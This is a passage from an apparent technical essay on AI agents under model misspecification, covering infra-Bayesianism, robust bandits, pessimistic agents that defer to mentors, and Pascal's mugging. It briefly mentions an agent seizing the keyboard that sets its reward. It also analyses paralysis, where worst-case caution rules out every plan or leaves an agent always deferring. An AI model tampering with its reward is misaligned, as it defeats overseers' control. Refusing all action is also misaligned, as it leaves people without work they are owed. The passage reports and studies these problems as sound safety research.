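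Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make, and no client ever quit. Each answer was direct evidence about which model was right, so most of the kept models soon made similar enough predictions that caution did little harm. The bandit agent had nobody to ask, so the episode ended when its guardrail rejected every lever.

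## What to do when none of the hypotheses is true

The bound on the true hypothesis's weight, the precedent theorem and the bounds on harm all assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If H1 to H5 are all wrong, updating carefully and discarding little won't give the agent a true hypothesis. Such misspecification is probably normal for any agent that acts outside a game or a simulation.

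### Why the truth is usually missing

The simplest reason why none of an agent's hypotheses is true is that the world is too large for the agent to model exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's own. Any hypothesis the agent can evaluate must be simpler than the world, so it will be wrong somewhere.

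The agent is also part of its world, so a true model would have to include the agent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on what learning theory can guarantee in general environments, notes that this creates a paradox, because an agent with an exact model of itself could look up its next action and then do the opposite.

A similar problem arises when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Game theorists call it the grain-of-truth problem, after work by Kalai and Lehrer in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Each assumes that the other's strategy comes from some class and wants to do well against every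 strategy in that class. But the strategy that achieves this may lie outside the class, and if Alice uses it, Bob's assumption about her is false. Suppose the class contains every strategy that depends only on the last five rounds. Alice will usually have to remember more than five rounds to learn which strategy Bob is using. Extending the class to ten rounds doesn't help, because she will then usually have to remember more than ten.

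*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves the problem in principle by constructing a class of environments in which Bayesian agents can meet other Bayesian agents of equal power and still have a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects it. The construction gives every player access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the same device. The resulting strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can't determine how close they are. Kosoy and Pathak describe the search for a general and natural class as open, and a machine that has to act today still lacks a true hypothesis.

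### What Bayes' rule does without a true hypothesis

Bayes' rule works just as smoothly on a list of false hypotheses. The weights still add up to one, and one model may still end up with nearly all of the weight. Which model that is depends on relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a model Q it is

D(P, Q) = the sum over outcomes y of P(y) × ln(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

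A model's D is zero if the model is exactly right, and otherwise it measures how much worse the model predicts than the truth does, per observation and on a logarithmic scale. After n observations, the weight of model 1 relative to model 2 has typically changed by a factor of about e to the power n × (D₂ − D₁), so the model with the smaller D ends up with almost all the weight. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) credits this result to Berk (1966). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for very large families of models and showed how fast the weight concentrates. The result needs some care, since Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual conditions aren't enough.

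The closest model can be badly wrong about the one event that matters. Suppose a plan runs every day, and each day is good, poor or a disaster:

| | Good | Poor | Disaster | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Model X | 0.7 | 0.299999 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| Model Y | 0.6 | 0.399999 | 0.000001 | 0.0278 |
| Model Z | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.0216 |

An agent that starts with equal weights on X and Y will, after 1,000 days, typically favour X by about three billion to one. The agent is then practically certain that the daily chance of disaster is one in a million, when the true chance is one in a thousand. The chance of at least one disaster in those 1,000 days is 63%. If each disaster loses 5,000 points, the plan loses an average of 5 points a day to disasters, while the agent expects to lose 0.005.

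When the disaster comes, the agent learns nothing from it. X and Y gave the disaster the same probability, so their weights don't change, and the agent again puts the chance of a disaster the next day at one in a million.

Adding model Z, which has the right probability of disaster, doesn't help. Bayes' rule favors models that are accurate overall, and nearly all of the data are about ordinary days. Each disaster multiplies Z's weight relative to X by 1,000, but 1,000 days contain only about one disaster. The ordinary days divide Z's relative weight by about seven billion, because Z overestimates how often poor days occur. Z's weight ends up nearly seven million times smaller than X's, and any of the cut-off rules would eventually drop it.

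More data make this worse. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) explains that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a bad model generally doesn't. Tempering widens the posterior but leaves X as the closest model. With a power of 0.1, the posterior takes ten times as many days to concentrate on X. Many of the other methods Jewson reviews make estimates less sensitive to outliers. That is useful if the outliers are typing errors, but Jewson notes that an outlier can equally be a sign that the model is missing something. A disaster is an outlier of that sort, and a planner shouldn't want to discount it.

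When every model is wrong, an agent's actions affect which one it comes to believe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior concentrates on the models that are closest to the truth given the mix of actions taken so far. An agent that has followed plan A for years will therefore favor the model that best describes the results of plan A, and that model may be very inaccurate about plan B.

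A very broad list of hypotheses can do better than these examples suggest. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which the even-numbered bits all have the same value and the odd ones follow any pattern, even one that no program could compute. Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits confidently, even when no hypothesis on its list is true. According to the essay, nobody knows whether it also learns the bias when the even bits are only biased towards one value.

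### A catch-all hypothesis

An agent can avoid claiming that its list of hypotheses is complete by adding one more, "none of the above", with a weight of, say, 1%. But Bayes' rule can't update this hypothesis, because it doesn't specify a probability for the data. Caprio and Gong (2023), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, note more generally that the rule requires the probability of an event before it happens, which is hard to supply for an event that nobody anticipated.

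The designer could make the catch-all predict every outcome with equal probability. In the example above, it would give each kind of day a probability of one third. Since X predicts ordinary days far better, about twenty of them would lower the catch-all's probability from 1% to less than one in a million. That probability would recover sharply if a disaster came the next day, but not if one came a year later.

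Alternatively, the agent could keep the catch-all's weight at 1% whatever happens. It then needs a value for each plan under the catch-all. If every plan gets the same value, however low, the catch-all has almost no effect on the choice. In the running example, plan B's lead over plan A shrinks from 4.685 to 4.638. If untried plans get a lower value than familiar ones, the catch-all does affect the choice, but only because the designer has decided in advance that untried plans are dangerous. That may be a sensible policy, but it would be more honest to state it explicitly.

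A catch-all is more useful as an alarm. An agent can check whether its surviving hypotheses predict as well as they should if one of them were true, and ask for help if they don't. But in the example, the alarm would not go off until the first disaster, because X predicts disaster-free days almost perfectly.

### Replacing one distribution with a set

A hypothesis can give a range instead of a single number, such as a daily chance of disaster between 0 and 0.002. The hypothesis is then a credal set, and the agent judges a plan by its lowest average over the set. If each disaster loses 5,000 points, the agent would allow for a loss of 10 points a day, which is twice the true figure but much better than 0.005.

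The set of distributions contains the truth about disasters even though nobody knows what it is. The set can also describe things that have no fixed probability. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it may behave in ways that depend on what the robot did last week. A wide enough set of distributions can cover whatever they do.

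An agent that updates every distribution in a credal set separately may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, as in the urn example. This is tolerable for a bandit player who makes a fresh choice each round, but not for an agent that has to carry out a long plan.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism combines credal sets with reinforcement learning and fixes how they are updated. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, proposed it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Their agent aims to learn some properties of the true environment, for instance that every other bit is 0, rather than the whole environment. A hypothesis states such a property and leaves everything else open. When planning, the agent imagines that an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, chooses whatever is left open so as to do the most harm.

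The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. It can average them in a weighted mixture, as in ordinary Bayesian planning. It can also take their unweighted union and use the lowest expected value that any of them gives, called the lower expectation. The union suits cases where nobody can justify any weights, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

Mixtures and unions can be nested. In the running example, suppose the designer is confident that H4 and H5 together deserve 0.5% but can't say how to divide it. The agent can form the union of H4 and H5 and mix it with the others at that weight:

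plan B: 18 + 1.26 + 0.30 + 0.005 × (−5,000) = −5.44

Plan A still comes to 9.895, because H4 and H5 give the same result for it. The agent picks plan A without treating the disaster as certain, while still taking H1, H2 and H3 into account.

The update is best explained with an example from *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, with no weights between them:

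| | Coin shows tails | Coin shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 for either answer | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" |

When the coin shows tails, the agent clearly should say "tails". It is harder to decide what the agent should say when the coin shows heads. If it always says "tails", it averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5 in either case. If it repeats what the coin shows, it averages 1 and 0.25, which guarantees only 0.25. Among plans that don't randomise, always saying "tails" has the highest guaranteed average.

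Now suppose the coin comes up heads, and the agent updates both environments in the usual way and ignores the tails branch. Either answer could now earn 0, so the two look equally good. If REVERSE HEADS gave 0.1 instead of 0 for "heads", the agent would prefer "heads" and abandon its plan, though always saying "tails" would still have been the better plan before the toss.

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of what it would have earned in the branch that didn't happen. That branch had a probability of one half, and the agent would have said "tails" there, so it contributed 0.5 to the average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent stores these numbers as offsets and adds them to whatever it can still earn:

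- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in COPY, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the minimum is 0.25.
- "tails": 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in COPY, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the minimum is 0.5.

These are the same totals as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan. The full rule then rescales the totals, which doesn't change their ranking. If there were only one environment, the offset would add the same constant to every option, so the rule would reduce to Bayes' rule. When there are several, the offsets differ between environments and help determine which one is the worst case. The drawback is that the agent has to know what it would have done, and what that would have earned, in every branch that the observation rules out.

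### What an agent can learn about a partly described world

Ordinary learning guarantees can fail completely when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses are all machines with finitely many internal states. The agent takes an action that incurs a loss for as long as its observations follow one pattern, with a 1 in every position whose number isn't divisible by a square larger than 1, and a 0 elsewhere. None of these machines is likely to produce the pattern for long, so the agent has low regret on every hypothesis. In a world that always follows the pattern, the agent keeps taking that action and incurring the loss forever.

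A partial hypothesis can rule out this flaw without describing the whole pattern. An example is the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0, with anything possible elsewhere. Suppose the agent loses a point for each 1 and for each bad action. Murphy could put a 1 in about 67% of the positions. If he follows the pattern instead, he places a 1 in only 61% of them, but he tricks a flawed agent into taking the bad action and losing another point every turn. Any agent that does well under this hypothesis therefore can't have the flaw. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend, covers a related use, in which a simplified map of a decision problem ignores the detailed dynamics but still yields guarantees for the full problem.

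Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned this into a precise learning problem, which later papers call robust bandits. Each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set. An adversary picks the true hypothesis at the start and keeps it secret. In each round the learner chooses an arm, the adversary chooses any distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Over T rounds,

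regret = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward

where V* is the highest average reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. The learner competes with somebody who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

This is a modest standard. Suppose the true hypothesis is that arm 1 pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Then V* is 0.4, and always playing arm 2 gives no regret, even if the actual probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. However, several hypotheses can be true at once, because a narrow set and a wide one may both contain what the adversary does. A learner with low regret on all the true hypotheses earns about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees.

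Appel and Kosoy proved new regret bounds for this kind of problem in 2025. For robust linear bandits, regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. An earlier bound grew the same way in T, but with the square of the hypothesis class's dimension, and the new one grows only with the dimension itself. For reinforcement learning over T episodes, with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the old and new bounds are, up to logarithmic factors,

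old: H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3)

new: H × (S³ × A × T)^(1/2)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than the old one only once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 100 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that is 200 million episodes.

Their algorithm estimates what each action leads to, then picks actions at random, with probabilities chosen to keep regret low under every hypothesis similar to that estimate. It isn't computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of linear robust bandits, with regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They also show that small generalisations of the problem are computationally hard.

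These regret bounds don't apply to traps, such as plan B if it really is irreversible. In the bandit setting, one round doesn't affect what the learner can do in later ones, and the reinforcement-learning bound assumes that the world resets after each episode.

### The 2026 proof of concept

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of evaluators, each consisting of a scaled probability distribution and an offset. It scores a policy by computing the policy's value under every evaluator and taking the lowest.

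Aryal and colleagues first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent matches an ordinary Bayesian agent when it has a single evaluator, and the results were identical on four two-armed bandits. They then tried the two arms just described, with payoff probabilities in the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8 respectively. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2. It loses at most 0.3 per round relative to someone who knows the actual probabilities, while an agent that always plays arm 1 can lose 0.5. The comparison with Bayesian agents is weak because each of them was certain of one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also play arm 2.

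Another task was a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1. A predictor puts $10 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

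The most informative test has two arms with payoff probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in random order. In a risky world, the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign weights to "safe" and "risky", while the infra-Bayesian agent does not. Some Bayesian agents pick the arm with the highest average payoff. Others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as though it were true. The table gives the median regret relative to the best policy for the actual world.

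| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, highest average | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, highest average | 1% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, highest average | 1% | 0.4 |
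| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 |

The figures are consistent with 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of the large loss each time the agent pulls the dangerous arm. If so, a regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the dangerous arm, and a regret of 609.6 to about 63 pulls. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, so it gave up nearly everything it could have gained.

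If we take these medians at face value, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian who puts 1% on "risky" when at least about one world in sixteen is risky. A Bayesian with the right prior does at least as well in both settings. The experiment therefore supports the earlier argument for caution when weights may be badly wrong. It provides little evidence about missing hypotheses, because every agent's list included both the safe and the risky worlds.

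The agent also handles only stateless problems, in which its actions never change the situation it faces next, so it can lose 1,000 points but can't get stuck. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions, larger hypothesis classes and continuous states as future work, and note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Objections to sets and worst cases

One objection is that choosing a set is no easier than choosing a prior. The infra-Bayesian agent plays arm 2 because 0.4 is more than 0.3. If the designer had put arm 1's lower limit at 0.41, the agent would always play arm 1. The designer's choice of limits therefore matters as much as H5's weight does in the running example. The defence is that the designer needs to know less to specify a range than a full distribution, and the guarantee holds for everything inside the range. That is an advantage when the designer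 knows hard limits, such as the most a machine can physically do, but a much smaller one when the limits are guesses. Appel and Kosoy say, correctly, that their framework makes the realizability assumption much weaker, but the actual world still has to stay inside one of the sets.

The other objection is that worst-case assumptions can be too pessimistic. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* imagines an agent that has learned only that a hot stove burns. The agent assumes that a malevolent force called Murphy controls everything else, so it expects rain and stubbed toes. If the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses can explain why Murphy would allow this. Its guarantees then no longer apply, and it has no reason to avoid touching the stove. The essay considers adding hypotheses that limit the average harm from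 everything unrelated to the stove, but finds no satisfactory way to choose the period for the average.

A designer who worries about leaving out the truth will also be tempted to widen the sets. If both arms' ranges started at 0, however, both lower expectations would be 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either arm.

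## What to do when caution rules out every plan

If an agent scores each plan by the worst outcome that any of its hypotheses predicts, keeping more hypotheses can leave it unable to choose between plans. As the set grows, there will eventually be at least one hypothesis for every plan, including doing nothing, that predicts disaster.

### How a larger kept set leads to paralysis

Suppose the agent in the running example can also shut down, which is worth 0 under all five hypotheses. Plan A still has the highest minimum, at 8. Now the agent adds two hypotheses to its kept set, each with a weight of one in a million. Under one, plan A is slowly wearing out a part whose failure will cause a loss of 5,000. Under the other, shutting down causes the same loss. Both otherwise agree with H1.

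| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over H1 to H5 | 8 | −5,000 | 0 |
| Minimum over all seven | −5,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Average over the worst 1%, all seven | 8.0 | −492 | −0.5 |

All three plans now have the same minimum. The tie is dangerous as well as unhelpful, because an agent that breaks ties at random may carry out plan B, which it previously avoided. The tail average still ranks plan A first because it accounts for the new hypotheses' low weight.

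Hypotheses like these are easy to construct. For any action, a short program can describe a world that behaves normally until the agent takes that action and then gives no reward, like the copy in the precedent theorem. The program can also specify a time step, so this works even for familiar actions. Data from the first 999,999 steps fits "plan A becomes fatal at step 1,000,000" as well as it fits the truth. Specifying one of the first million steps takes about 20 bits, so under a complexity prior each such hypothesis starts with roughly a millionth of the truth's weight. An agent that keeps hypotheses with this little weight will have one against every action at each of the first million steps.

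Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, under which the agent assumes that at each later step it has some probability of taking the worst action instead of the best. In an online summary of the design, Cohen says he is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He guesses that a much lower β would be enough to stop it from seizing the keyboard that sets its reward. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, commented that a safe enough version might always defer to its mentor and so be useless.

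An operator can recognise paralysis from the agent's logs, which show the guardrail rejecting most actions or the best plans all tying at the lowest value on the scale. The kept set of hypotheses may be too large, or the situation may really be that dangerous. Recording which hypothesis gives each plan its minimum value helps to distinguish the two cases. If a different hypothesis with very low weight rules out each plan, and a slightly stricter cut-off restores a clear ranking, the kept set is probably too large. If one well-supported hypothesis rules out most of the plans, the operator should take the warning seriously.

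### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor to choose whenever its best plan has a minimum of zero. It also asks at other times, because otherwise it might settle for a poor plan with a minimum just above zero. At each step, the agent draws one world model at random according to the posterior weights. It also keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor, which it updates whenever the mentor acts, and draws one of those. It then compares two numbers:

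- X is the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
- Y is the highest minimum among the agent's own plans.

Finally, it draws a random positive number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, it asks the mentor. With X at 0.8 and Y at 0.5, it has a 15% chance of asking. If Y rises to 0.7, the chance falls to 5%. Because Z can be arbitrarily close to zero, it sometimes asks even when the mentor's advantage is small.

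Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking approaches zero. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy kept outperforming the agent's by some fixed margin. The probability of asking would then not shrink to zero, so the agent would keep seeing what the mentor does and what happens next. All the kept hypotheses would eventually predict those results accurately, and the minimum value they give for acting like the mentor would rise to the true value. Since the agent follows the plan with the highest minimum, it would then do at least as well as the mentor by itself.

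This holds for any β below 1, provided the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes. An agent that defers for a thousand years and then gradually stops would satisfy it, so Shah's worry remains. The theorem also measures the agent's performance only from its current situation, a standard that Plaut and colleagues criticise, so an agent already in a trap would satisfy it too. Any protection against traps has to come from the precedent theorem.

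The theorem about matching the mentor also explains why the agent doesn't become a copy of the mentor who tosses a fair coin. With heads paying 1 and tails 0.5, that mentor's policy always has a value of 0.75. In the long run, the agent has to match this from every step onwards. Take a step at which it chooses tails, and suppose that from there on heads never made up more than half of its choices. The best order would then be tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, since earlier rewards count for more. The value of that sequence is

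1/2 + 1/2 × γ ÷ (1 + γ)

which is about 0.737 for γ = 0.9 and below 0.75 for any γ below 1. To reach 0.75, the agent has to choose heads more than half the time.

When caution rules out every other plan, the agent can still ask its mentor, but only because the rule doesn't score asking by its worst case across the hypotheses the agent has kept. Under one of those hypotheses, the mentor's next action may well be disastrous, so an agent that scored asking like any other plan could rule that out too. The designer therefore has to decide in advance that the mentor is safe enough.

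### Acting only where the models agree

An imitator gives up most of the chance to outperform its mentor, but its task is simpler because it only has to predict what the mentor would do, not how the world will respond. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that compares the models of the mentor it has kept. It takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks the mentor the rest of the time. Suppose three models put the mentor's probability of choosing plan A at 0.95, 0.99 and 1, and of choosing plan B at 0.05, 0.01 and 0. The imitator takes plan A 95% of the time, never takes plan B on its own, and asks the mentor the remaining 5% of the time.

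As long as the kept set includes the true model of the person, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person would be. Keeping more models can only lower these probabilities, so the imitator asks more questions instead of facing a tie between plans. If every action has a kept model that rules it out, the imitator asks every time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer. Over the imitator's whole life, if w is the true model's prior weight,

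expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. But the bound is extremely loose. The test with the travel agent has 17 possible actions, 531,441 models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. With equal prior weights, the bound comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in the run. The bound therefore doesn't explain why the imitator asked only about 487 times. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

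They also prove that if an event is sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The proof assumes that the true model stays in the kept set and that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. At the travel agent's settings, though, the guarantee is meaningful only for events the person would cause with probability below 10 to the power −10¹⁶. The theorems show that safe imitation is possible in a world that never restarts, which earlier theory hadn't shown. The evidence that it could be practical comes from one toy problem.

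### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The pessimistic agent and the imitator both need a weighted list of models that includes the true one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that repeating what the mentor did in a similar situation adds only limited risk compared with what the mentor would do now, at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent tries to get through T rounds without a catastrophe, learning only from the mentor's answers and never observing how close it came to disaster.

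The first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose situations are points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to find the safe action in another. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks for help in 100 sections has to guess in the other 9,900 and gets about half of them wrong. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

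The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. It can then use an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's choice, and ask the mentor when the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor made the predicted choice. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. As the number of rounds T grows, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the proportion of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

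In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that have to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in worlds with traps and no resets. They compare the agent with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent stuck in a trap no longer counts as a success. If describing a situation takes n dimensions, their bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as

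T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

If we ignore constants and logarithms, this allows the agent to ask in about 3% of a million rounds when n = 1, but in about 53% when n = 10. Getting down to 10% with ten dimensions would take 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also assumes the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, and so can always recognise an unfamiliar one.

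Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that has no mentor but can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but can be negative by any amount. The agent knows that acting gives a positive reward in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around it, and stops acting in any part of the region where it has evidence that acting is harmful. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero.

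Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose all T situations are at distance T from the familiar one, and the reward for acting is either 1 everywhere or 1 − LT everywhere, with equal probability. Abstaining reveals nothing about which is true. With L = 1 and T = 100, the first attempt to act has an expected regret of 49.5, while never acting has an expected regret of 50. Both are about half the total reward available in the favourable case. If losses matter more than missed gains, doing nothing is sensible here, but only because Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is safe. That is true of a program that recommends investments but not of a car in fast traffic.

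### Testing before acting

Sometimes the agent can find out safely whether the feared hypothesis is true. In the running example, let plan C be to pay a fee c for a test that shows for certain whether H5 is true, and then to follow plan A if it is and plan B if it isn't. Before the fee, the average value of plan C is

19.58 + 0.001 × 8 = 19.588

where 19.58 is the contribution of H1 to H4 to plan B's average.

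| Score | Plan A | Plan C before the fee | Plan C beats plan A if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.895 | 19.588 | c is below 9.693 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 8.5 | 8.8 | c is below 0.3 |
| Minimum over H1 to H5 | 8 | 5 | never |

On average, plan C also beats plan B if the fee is below about 5. More importantly, plan C's average barely depends on H5's exact weight. If that weight rises from 0.0005 to 0.002, plan B's average falls from 17.09 to 9.56, while plan C's falls only from 19.594 to 19.576. The agent no longer has to guess the weight, which nobody can estimate, because the test result determines whether it follows plan B.

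An agent that uses the minimum won't pay for the test, however small the fee. Plan C's minimum of 5 comes from H4, under which the test gives the all-clear and plan B then does worse than plan A. A test that also detected H4 would raise plan C's minimum to 8 − c, which is still below plan A's 8. The fee lowers the minimum by its full amount, but the possible gain under H1 doesn't raise it. This is a serious weakness, since an agent too cautious to act needs information most. A designer who prefers a minimum can take it over a range of weights instead of over single hypotheses. If H5's weight is between 0.0005 and 0.002, an agent using this rule would pay up to about 9.68 for the test.

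Real tests can be wrong. The gauge from the first section shows red with probability 0.9 if H5 is true and 0.1 otherwise. If the agent reads it once and follows plan B only after a green reading, its average before any fee is about 18.12, so it should pay up to 8.22 for the reading rather than follow plan A. But under H5 it still has a 10% chance of losing 5,000, and its average over the worst 1% is −41. If it takes four independent readings and follows plan B only when all four are green, its average over the worst 1% rises to 8.65, slightly better than plan A's 8.5. An agent that uses this worst-case average would therefore pay up to about 0.15 for all four readings.

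The test also has to be safe under the hypotheses the agent takes seriously, and its result has to depend on which of them is true. A small-scale trial of plan B fails the first condition if even a small trial would be fatal under H5, and the second if only a full-scale attempt would be. A simulation is safe, but it can only reveal the dangers its designers built into it.

### When tiny probabilities take over

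Some hypotheses are too unlikely for anyone to test, but their stakes are so high that they still determine which plan is chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But someone who maximises expected value can't dismiss the threat just by giving it a tiny probability, because the stranger can always name a larger number of victims. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger promises a huge reward instead.

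A complexity prior does little to stop unlikely hypotheses with enormous death tolls from ruling out every plan. The number 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, so a hypothesis with that many deaths needs only a slightly longer program than one with a thousand. The longer program may lower the hypothesis's weight by a factor of a million or a billion, but the number of deaths increases by a far larger factor.

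In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, they will needlessly end up poor by repeatedly paying for bets they never win. Nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to come up, which undermines the usual defence of maximizing expected utility, that it does best in the long run. The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. That threshold would keep H5 and drop the two hypotheses that stopped the agent from acting.

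Hayden Wilkinson argues against such thresholds in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism is his name for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. Suppose someone can exchange a sure benefit for a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger. Most people who care about the total benefit would accept. If the exchange is repeated 2,000 times, each time multiplying the benefit by a thousand and the probability by 0.99, the chance of getting anything falls to about two in a billion. Anyone who still prefers the original benefit must either refuse one of the exchanges, however large the increase, or give up the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on distant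 events that those choices can't affect.

Wilkinson's argument is strongest when the probabilities are known. An agent that has guessed its weights can use a threshold without implying that unlikely disasters don't matter. It can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵, so any decision that depends on the difference is arbitrary. That seems a good enough reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't show where to set it.

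A cut-off for which hypotheses the agent keeps is also a threshold of this kind. With a floor of 0.0001, the agent ignores a hypothesis with a weight of 0.00009, whatever it predicts. A minimum rule also makes the jump at the threshold much bigger than in Monton's proposal, because a hypothesis just above the floor can rule out a plan on its own, whereas in Monton's proposal a possibility just above the threshold counts only in proportion to its probability.

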